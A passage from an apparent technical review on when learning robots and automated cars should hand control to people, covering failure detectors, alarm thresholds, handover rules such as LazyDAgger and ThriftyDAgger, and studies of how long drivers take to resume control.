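The two pushing tasks differ only in the demonstrations. With two experts, who turned the object in opposite directions, the ensemble went from flagging nearly everything to missing most failures. Lee and colleagues think its copies already disagreed so much on the training data that further disagreement no longer revealed real departures. But all three methods used the same percentile on each task, so the ensemble might have done better with its own threshold. Diff-DAgger missed a third of the charger failures and raised an alarm in almost half of the successful runs on the two-expert task. It also measures only whether an action is familiar, so it could easily miss a practised grasp of the wrong object.

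### Predicting failure

Another approach is to train a detector on successful and failed runs. Gu and colleagues looked at the internal activations of a vision-language-action policy, the intermediate numbers its network computes to produce an action. In failed runs, these activations fell into one region even when the tasks were different. In one example, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

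SAFE feeds the activations to a small network of one or two layers that outputs a failure score. Each training run needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. However, the first seconds of a failed run then count as failing even if the robot had done nothing wrong yet.

Gu and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, one version of SAFE achieved 81.4 per cent on tasks seen in training and 78.0 per cent on tasks held back from it. LogpZO, a detector that learns what familiar activations look like, fell from 79.7 to 71.0 per cent. This fits the idea that failures look more alike across tasks than familiar activations do. However, SAFE needs failed runs to train on, and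 these are expensive to collect with real cars, though easy to generate in simulation.

Scores of this kind can overstate how well a detector works. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied 262 failed runs, all of which ended at the time limit of 220 steps. A detector that only counted elapsed time therefore separated them perfectly from the successes. Another, which counted the time since the robot's hand last made progress, scored 97.9 per cent over whole runs but 63.7 per cent when it could use only the early part of each run, while there was still time to act.

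ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of success directly. It learns a function Q from experience, with a value of 1 at the goal. Everywhere else, Q should equal γ times its value at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. Risk is then

Risk = 1 − Q

A robot stuck in a bottleneck gets a low Q because runs from there seldom reach the goal. But Q also falls with distance from the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from certain success has a Q of about 0.61 and a risk of 0.39, so a healthy run looks riskier at its start than near its end. Q is also a learned estimate, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only near states it was trained on. Elsewhere, the robot has to rely on the novelty signal to detect trouble.

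### Setting the threshold

Engineers have to choose the value of each signal that triggers a call for help. They usually record the signal during successful runs and pick a high percentile. Conformal calibration sets the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. In its simplest form, engineers collect 99 successful runs that were not used to train the detector, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 5 per cent. SAFE varies the threshold during the run, following the average score of successful runs plus a margin.

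This guarantee covers only successful runs. It does not limit how many failures the detector misses, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent does not mean that 95 per cent of alarms are genuine.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to have come in any order. A new task, a worn gripper or a retrained policy breaks that assumption. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several detectors to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. The actual rate was about 7 per cent for simple detectors tested on new runs of the same tasks, and 26.5 per cent for a detector modelled on SAFE and tested on tasks it had not seen. The guarantee is therefore weakest under changed conditions, which are what a drift detector is meant to catch. Engineers can at least recalibrate after changes they make themselves, as Diff-DAgger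 does each time it updates the policy.

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its detector using the moments just before a person took over. It sets the threshold at the lowest score found in those moments, so that the detector would have fired before every recorded takeover. Because there were only five to eight corrections per task, one overcautious takeover could make the detector too sensitive everywhere.

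### Who decides, and when control goes back

A gate can be a person, as in HG-DAgger, where a supervisor watches the robot and takes over at will. A supervisor can respond to things no signal measures, such as a hand closing on the wrong bowl, and drivers sometimes act before any alert. But somebody must watch all the time, which people do poorly when little goes wrong, and one person can't watch a whole fleet. A machine gate leaves people free for other work until it alerts them, but they may not notice a problem it misses.

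In SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in 2017, the system decides when to hand over control. A classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold. If so, the supervisor takes control until the classifier predicts that the difference is back within the threshold. When the difference is close to the threshold, control can switch back and forth every few steps.

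Each flip has a cost, because the supervisor must drop other work, take the controls and understand the situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the person performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, for the same amount of human control.

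LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The supervisor takes over when the predicted difference between their action and the policy's exceeds the upper threshold, and keeps control until the difference falls below the lower one. During the takeover, the system measures the difference instead of predicting it, by comparing what the supervisor does with what the policy would have done. In training, LazyDAgger also adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees more of the surrounding states.

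In simulations of three walking or running robots, with a trained program as supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches between robot and supervisor control than SafeDAgger. But its interventions were sometimes longer, so on two of the robots it reduced the supervisor's total burden only if a switch took more time than 4.3 actions on one and 7.6 on the other.

In the physical test, a robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Hoque and colleagues trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and ran ten trials with each gate, without further learning. The policy alone never finished. It succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, against 53 switches and 34 actions for SafeDAgger. Making 32 fewer switches in exchange for nine more actions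 saves the supervisor effort if a switch takes more than 0.28 times as much effort as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot never requested the help it needed, which a better rule for returning control cannot fix.

The difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is a crude measure of danger. They can take very different paths through empty space without harm, but a small difference during a grasp can make it fail. ThriftyDAgger calls the supervisor if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It returns control only when the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

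The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold sits at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has visited. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent, so each was close to the budget but together they came to nearly twice that. The budget also controls how often the robot calls for help regardless of the danger, so an excellent policy and a dreadful one would both call in the worst 1 per cent of their states.

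In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps with help available. In a separate study, ten people each looked after three such robots and played a card-matching game between calls, except under HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots continuously.

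| Method | Success alone (of 100) | Success with help (of 20) | Human actions per successful training run | Tasks completed by three robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 19.8 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 35.1 | – | – |
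| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 7.8 | – | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Removing either the novelty gate or the risk gate from ThriftyDAgger cut unaided success from 73 to 49, which is good evidence that the two gates provide different information. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. It collected more than twice as many human actions in each successful training run, so some of its advantage may come from extra data rather than better timing. Extra data doesn't explain the three-robot study, where users completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and took fewer actions (179 against 198). People had trouble monitoring three robots at once, and it helped to have a gate that called them when needed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had ten participants and used simulated robots.

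Hoque and colleagues also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials after training with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With help available, it succeeded every time with either method.

### How many alarms are genuine

Real departures are rare in a system good enough to deploy, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's detector runs one check a second, gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of checks, and catches 95 per cent of real departures, which happen once every 100 hours. At 3,600 checks an hour, it would give 360 false alarms in 100 hours and, on average, 0.95 genuine ones. Only about 0.3 per cent of alarms would be genuine, so a driver who learned to ignore them would nearly always be right.

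Requiring two alarms in a row appears to solve the problem. If errors on successive checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to one in a million checks, or 0.36 in 100 hours. The first two checks would catch a real departure about 90 per cent of the time, and roughly 70 per cent of alarms would be genuine. The system would drift for one more second before the alarm.

The errors are seldom independent, because their causes, such as low sun or a wet road, last longer than a second. If each false alarm has an even chance of persisting to the next check, each additional check only halves the number of false alarms, to 1.8 an hour for two in a row and 0.9 for three. Requiring three adds two seconds of delay, and still only about 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Checking ten times a second would shorten the delay, but neighbouring checks would be even more alike. Diff-DAgger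 required two consecutive violations on most of its tasks, and Lee and colleagues say that this greatly reduced false alarms. How much it would help elsewhere depends on how long the causes of false alarms last.

### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

A false alarm can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a simulated robot could afford if every alarm made it stop, reset the scene and start again. They priced a reset at 1 and a typical successful run at 0.1. With one policy, 13.7 per cent of runs failed by running out of time, at a cost of about 0.23 each. A perfect detector would save that 0.23 by stopping the run at once. Stopping a good run would waste about 1.24, which is the price of the reset and a new attempt, less the time the good run still needed. The gains and losses balance when

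0.863 × f × 1.24 = 0.137 × 0.23

so the highest affordable false-alarm rate f is about 2.9 per cent, even for a perfect detector. The one that counted time since progress caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. It could afford a rate of 1.0 per cent and had one of 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without it. Over 15 comparisons, no real detector was shown to beat never intervening, although the usual accuracy and timing measures approved of them in 61 of 75 verdicts.

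These results assume that a failure wastes only time. If each failure also broke something worth ten resets, then by the same arithmetic a detector that caught every failure could stop more than half of all good runs and still be worth using. Designers of cars and surgical robots should therefore redo the calculation with their own costs. Intervention is also more worthwhile when failures are frequent. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34 per cent of runs, the SAFE-style detector sometimes lowered the total cost.

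Late alarms were another problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state at regular intervals, restarted it from each point and recorded how often the robot then succeeded. Only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which the policy alone succeeded at least half the time. Adding a short scripted manoeuvre, in which the arm froze, sometimes let go, and drew back, raised this to 33. In half of those runs, the last such point had passed by step 64. For a weakened version of the policy, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

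Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a similar self-repair method. When a detector like SAFE predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent path and the unchanged policy tries again. Like LazyDAgger, the method uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping. For one policy, a retreat starts when the predicted failure probability reaches 0.97 and ends when it drops below 0.2 or the retreat reaches its maximum length. The method also adds a pause of 50 steps before another retreat can start.

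On LIBERO's long tasks, the best setting for π0.5 raised success from 94.7 per cent with no intervention to 96.3 per cent. With a lower trigger threshold and longer retreats, success fell to 92.8 per cent. Landeg and Tambe suggest that frequent long retreats used up the time the robot needed. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the share of failures flagged from 80 to 96 per cent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 2.0 to 6.1 per cent.

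The better the policy, the less interference it can tolerate. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, express this with three rates: b is the policy's success rate alone, r is the share of those successes that survive supervision, and s is the share of failures that supervision rescues. Success under supervision is

br + (1 − b)s

The supervisor is a general vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, which checks the robot's cameras at intervals and by default lets the policy continue. If progress stalls or the robot goes for the wrong object, the model first rewords the instruction. It may move the arm itself only after two confirmed physical failures, and only for a limited number of steps. In 200 simulated household scenes, this kept 104 of the policy's 115 successes and rescued 37 of its 85 failures, so success rose from 57.5 to 70.5 per cent. If the supervisor kept successes and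 rescued failures at the same rates, a policy that succeeded 95 per cent of the time alone would fall to about 88 per cent.

At each decision, ForkCast predicts how far the task would progress if the robot continued, moved its camera for a better view, or planned a new reach, and it picks the best option instead of waiting for an alarm threshold to be crossed. When Wen and colleagues disturbed the tasks by moving or hiding the target object, ForkCast raised success from 13.3 to 30.0 per cent. Moving the camera every time reduced success on undisturbed tasks from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent, so it mattered that the system chose when to move it. Each choice took about 1.4 seconds of computing, plus the time to move the camera, which is acceptable for tabletop tasks but too slow for driving.

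None of these three systems calls a person. ForkCast's scores only rank the options available at one moment, so it still picks one when all three are hopeless. Even a version that knew the true outcome of each option succeeded on only 31.7 per cent of the disturbed tasks, so most of the remaining failures needed some other kind of help. To decide when to call for it, a system needs either an absolute estimate of its chances, with a threshold that is hard to set, or a simple rule such as a limit on attempts. Landeg and Tambe varied the number of retreats allowed to π0.5 from one to five and found no clear difference in success, which suggests that a robot loses little by calling a person after its first retreat fails.

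## How long people need to take back control

When a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway signals its driver to take over, it covers about 33 metres for every second the driver spends putting down a phone and finding the pedals. Designers of takeover requests must decide how many seconds to allow for this. More than a hundred experiments have measured how long drivers take, with average times ranging from under one second to almost twenty.

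### From the alert to the first deliberate action

Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate control action. In that time, the driver has to notice the alert, look up at the road, get hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene and choose what to do. These stages overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road.

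Cameras and sensors can time some of the stages separately. In 2014 Gold and Bengler reported that drivers with a time budget of five seconds first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5. With a budget of seven seconds, these times rose to 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. In a very similar experiment from 2013, the first deliberate action came after about 2.1 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.9 with the longer one. If we can combine the two sets of figures, more than half of the extra delay came after drivers had touched the wheel, while they were working out what to do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two further studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios.

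Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a deliberate action. A common rule is that the driver must turn the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way, because smaller movements may only steady the car. Other researchers stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so two experiments can report different times for the same behaviour.

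The start of the interval is also hard to identify when a supervising driver intervenes unprompted, as often happens at Level 2. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and studied 6,206 in which the car was only keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the studied takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Reaction times therefore can't be measured from the logged moment of disengagement, and most of what follows comes from experiments with an explicit request to take over.

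### The standard experiment

An experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), shows how researchers usually measure takeover time. The team put 32 BMW employees in a simulator built around a complete car on a moving platform. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. Participants worked on a visual search task, half on a hand-held tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The team told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring.

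After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the lane ahead. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would hit it, and the rest had seven. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though they had to check to know this. Eye tracking showed that four drivers had paid extra attention to the road because of the accident, so Gold and colleagues analysed only the other 28.

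| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking, mean (s) | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| First deliberate steering, mean (s) | 2.27 | 3.65 |
| Standard deviation, braking (s) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation, steering (s) | 0.66 | 1.33 |

Drivers given two more seconds of warning braked about a second later. They spent only part of the extra time deciding, so they still had more time for the manoeuvre. The standard deviations also doubled, so the slowest drivers used more of the extra time than the means suggest. Drivers given less warning reacted faster but handled the car worse afterwards.

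A second group drove the same route manually, with no warning tone. Those who had five seconds to avoid the accident responded after 1.23 seconds on average, compared with about 2.1 seconds for drivers who had been working on the tablet or screen. The difference of 0.9 seconds is weak evidence of how much inattention slows drivers, because the average for manual driving comes from only four people. Gold and colleagues had to leave out a fifth, who changed lane before the accident was visible.

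### What changes the average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, because one experiment can test only a few conditions. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had watched a 60-second countdown.

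Zhang and colleagues analysed these averages in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hand. Because everything else stays the same, these comparisons can show causes, but for many questions only a handful of studies had made them. They then correlated the averages with the conditions across all the studies. This uses far more data but makes causes harder to separate, because studies in advanced simulators, for instance, tended to recruit older drivers. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information and let the general level of the averages vary between studies.

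The table shows results from the first and third methods. The model's baseline case is an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car with a sound alert, no other traffic, and a driver who is doing a visual task with both hands free. The predicted mean takeover time for this case is 2.15 seconds.

| Condition | Change in mean within experiments (s) | Model's predicted mean (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of short | +1.35 | 3.43 (low urgency) |
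| Device held in the hand | +1.33 | 2.71 |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 | 2.15, against 1.95 without the task |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | – |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 | – |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41* | 2.15, against 2.66 without sound |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41* | 1.80 (vibration added to sound) |
| Other traffic | +0.49* | 2.58 |
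| Eyes closed instead of alert and without a task | +1.19* | – |

\* Five or fewer studies.

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the takeover time. Holding a device makes takeover 26 per cent longer, which adds 0.56 seconds when the takeover is urgent and about 0.9 seconds when it is not. The predicted mean for an urgent takeover with a device in hand and traffic nearby is 3.25 seconds.

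In all three methods, urgency and hand-held devices had a large effect on how long drivers took to regain control. Much of the delay from a device seems to be physical, because drivers in one of the reviewed experiments took longer to move their arms from the task to the wheel than to notice and understand the alert. Talking, listening and tasks that load the memory, such as mental arithmetic, had no clear effect on the average time. This is only limited reassurance, because a driver may act promptly without having understood the scene.

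Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although reactions generally slow with age and some studies compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

The type of alert matters mainly because a driver looking at a screen can miss a visual one on the dashboard. Once the request to take over includes sound or vibration, further refinements make little difference. In a 2019 experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, people watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual alert, 2.23 with sound, 2.18 with vibration and 1.95 with all three, but the standard deviation within each condition was about a second or more. Alerts that pointed towards the hazard did not shorten takeover times either, though Zhang and colleagues note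 that such alerts might still help drivers choose the right response.

Much of this research may underestimate how long people need, because drivers get faster with practice. They were a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested each person in more than one condition. Some experiments repeat the request very often. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, each request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took over. The owner of a good Level 3 car might go months without a request, so the first response in an experiment is probably a better guide to real driving than the average.

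### Takeovers without a deadline

Most of these experiments put an obstacle in the road, but a Level 3 car will often hand over control for routine reasons, such as an approaching motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no imminent danger.

In one study, 26 participants sat in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. Each completed two drives, one with nothing else to do during the automated stretches and one reading *National Geographic* during them. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice message and an icon prompted them to take control or give it back, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. The full results are in Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*.

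| | Median (s) | Fastest (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 4.57 | 1.98 | 25.75 |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 | 3.18 | 20.99 |

The slowest takeover lasted more than 25 seconds and came from the condition in which drivers had nothing else to do. Distraction can't explain it, but perhaps that driver saw no reason to hurry.

*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the medians 2.1 to 3.5 seconds above those in the earlier literature, depending on the task. The equipment may explain some of the difference, since drivers had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, whereas most experiments stop timing at the first movement of the wheel or pedal. But the requests came so often that they can't have surprised anyone, which should have made the times shorter.

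Eriksson and Stanton objected to using emergency reaction times to plan ordinary handovers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned that a lead time of, say, seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. Such reactions are acceptable when they avoid a crash, but they create unnecessary danger when the car is only leaving the motorway. Maps can show an exit or known roadworks minutes ahead, so there is no benefit in giving the driver so little time in these cases.

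### Why people take longer when they have longer

A driver's takeover time depends on both how quickly they could act and how quickly they thought they had to. Zhang and colleagues take this distinction between ability and motivation from earlier research on braking. Given plenty of time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. Both are sensible, and a designer who shortened the time budget to lower the average takeover time would discourage them.

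Perception also helps explain why drivers respond faster to urgent events. McDonald and colleagues reviewed computer models of takeovers in 2019 and, according to Wang and Zhou's summary, concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, a driver accumulates evidence of danger and acts once it reaches a threshold. One source of evidence is looming, the rate at which the gap ahead is closing relative to its size. When a stationary car is five seconds away, the gap shrinks by 20 per cent a second, compared with 14 per cent when it is seven seconds away. In such a model, the driver therefore reaches the threshold sooner in the more urgent case, even with the same willingness to act.

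Experiments on the time budget itself give uneven results. Liang and colleagues list these, among others:

| Experiment | Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan and others (2021) | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini and others (2023) | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and others (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

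In every case, drivers' mean takeover time rose by far less than the time budget, if it rose at all. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and also found that drivers tended to take longer when they had a larger budget. The largest recent estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), which combined 51 studies in a meta-regression, a statistical model that relates results to the conditions of each study. Each additional second of budget was associated with only a 1.8 per cent increase in takeover time.

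Two other results from Sekadakis and Yannis contradict the 2019 meta-analysis, in which Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to urgent events and more slowly in traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were 36.7 per cent longer for urgent requests and fell by about 11 per cent with each step up in traffic volume, possibly because busy roads keep drivers attentive. Comparisons between studies can mislead, because studies with busy roads may also differ in their tasks, alerts and instructions. Direct experiments support the older result, at least on traffic. In a 2016 experiment, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one. The result on urgency is harder to explain, but it also conflicts with what Gold and colleagues found when they changed only the time budget.

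The mean of 2.7 seconds describes drivers who mostly knew they were in an experiment and had only a few seconds to act, so engineers can't treat it as a fixed human reaction time that applies in any car. The 25-second takeover likewise isn't evidence that some drivers need 25 seconds in an emergency, because the experiment couldn't measure how fast that person would have taken over with a lorry stopped ahead.

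### From simulators to real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. According to L3Pilot (2020), a European research project on automated driving, only three of the 129 studies took place on roads and two on test tracks. Simulator times could be too long, because drivers who can't get hurt may feel less need to hurry, or too short, because participants know that something will happen within the hour.

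Eriksson's thesis compares takeover times in a simulator and on the road. Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two English motorways, where they received the same kind of requests as in the simulator. Their median time to resume control was 3.08 seconds, against 4.56 in the simulator, and the slowest took 15.41 seconds. However, the drivers in the Tesla could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk beside the wheel, which is quicker than finding a button on a tablet. They also had extra training, remained responsible for watching the road, and had a safety driver next to them. Any of these differences could explain why their median time was about a second and a half shorter.

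The thesis also reports a correlation of 0.97 between the road and simulator times, but the researchers sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before calculating it. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, since both can only rise. The result suggests that both distributions have a similar shape, with a long tail of slow responses, but it can't show that people who are slow in a simulator are also slow on the road.

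Takeover times in manufacturers' records are even shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Professional test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds in a set of 272 events that Google published in 2015. Because these drivers were paid to watch the road, it would be a mistake to use their times to plan for a Level 3 user who is watching a film.

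Better simulators do not clearly solve the problem. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple, low-fidelity experiments, but those experiments also tended to leave out the distracting task. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality after allowing for other differences. They think simulators can probably show which conditions make drivers slower, though the exact number of seconds may not carry over to real driving. This seems right, so a manufacturer still has to measure takeover times in its own car, with ordinary customers.

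### Working out a time budget

Suppose a manufacturer has done this and found a median of three seconds. Takeover times have a long right tail, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, is a reasonable first approximation. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the proportion of drivers who have not acted by time t is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 3) / 0.5)

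where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For seven seconds, ln(7/3) is 0.85, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.69. About 4.5 per cent of the curve lies above that. For ten seconds the result is 2.41, which leaves 0.8 per cent.

The mean of this distribution is 3.4 seconds. If a designer allowed exactly that long, 40 per cent of drivers would not have time to act, and most of the others would have too little time left to do anything useful, because takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate action and the car still has to stop or change lane afterwards. From 120 km/h, a car needs about 69 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and 139 metres at half that rate. The table assumes a stationary obstacle, a driver who brakes without steering, and a car that keeps its speed until the driver acts.

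| Time budget (s) | Distance at 120 km/h (m) | Drivers who have not acted when the car reaches the obstacle | Drivers who act too late to stop with hard braking | Drivers who act too late to stop with moderate braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 (the mean) | 113 | 40% | 95% | All |
| 7 | 233 | 4.5% | 16% | 55% |
| 10 | 333 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 9% |
| 15 | 500 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With seven seconds' warning, one driver in six would act too late to stop in the lane, even though the median time to take back control is three seconds. Many of these drivers could still steer round the obstacle if the next lane were free. The car can also help by slowing down as it issues the takeover request.

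The sensors' range has to be somewhat longer than the distances in the second column, because the system also needs time to detect that it can't handle the situation. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles over new kinds of alert. A car that can detect hazards only 233 metres ahead, and has no other warning of them, can keep a ten-second time budget by driving at 84 km/h.

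A small increase in the median takeover time causes a large increase in the proportion of drivers who respond very late. If everyone holds a phone and takes 26 per cent longer, as the statistical model predicts, the median rises to 3.8 seconds. The proportion who have not acted within seven seconds rises from 4.5 to 11 per cent, and the proportion who need more than ten seconds triples to 2.6 per cent. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. Takeover times therefore tend to vary more in conditions where the mean is longer, so adding the same fixed margin to every mean gives the least protection where drivers are slowest.

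Drivers will use some of any extra time they get, but a longer warning still helps. If the median time to take back control rises by 1.8 per cent for each extra second of warning, going from seven to ten seconds would raise it from 3.0 to about 3.2 seconds. The share of drivers who take back control too late would then fall from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent, rather than to the 0.8 per cent expected if the median stayed at 3.0 seconds.

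The bottom of the table is less reliable than the top. We can check the lognormal assumption against Eriksson's drivers who had no other task. The middle half of their times spanned only 1.6 seconds around a median of 4.6, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.26. On that curve, a takeover of 25.7 seconds is more than six standard deviations above the median and should practically never happen, yet one occurred among a few hundred. Real tails seem to be heavier than the curve predicts, perhaps because they include people who are doing something different, such as waiting or sleeping. Published averages can also miss the worst cases, since some studies leave out participants who never responded. No time budget is long enough for a driver who stays asleep, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their results cannot establish what budget is safe.

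Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time but worsen when it is unnecessarily long, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Recommendations from the experiments they reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. In one experiment, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget:

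time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from where the driver's eyes and hands are, and the buffer would leave room for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. In the experiments compared, takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets exceeded typical takeover times by an average of six seconds. Most of the budget is therefore buffer, and researchers know much less about how large the buffer should be. An average buffer, like an average takeover time, is too short for some drivers. Someone who is slow to take in the road scene, or who has a sleeping child on their lap, needs a longer buffer than the prediction is likely to show.

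All of this assumes that the system predicts that it will need help. A car outside its training coverage may detect the problem only as it happens. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond their limits. When the cars were about to leave their lane, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds beforehand on average, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both times are shorter than the 0.7 seconds that drivers in Gold and Bengler's experiment needed just to look at the road.

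## Keeping a supervisor attentive when little goes wrong

If a car alerts its driver only half a second before it leaves its lane, the driver must already be watching the road, as Level 2 drivers are supposed to be. But a good system can run for months without needing a correction, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Studies have since found that some drivers also look straight at a hazard and wait for the car to respond.

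### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why attention seemed to fade during a long watch. In his 1948 test, a pointer moved round a clock-like dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step, which participants had to report. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partly automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes.

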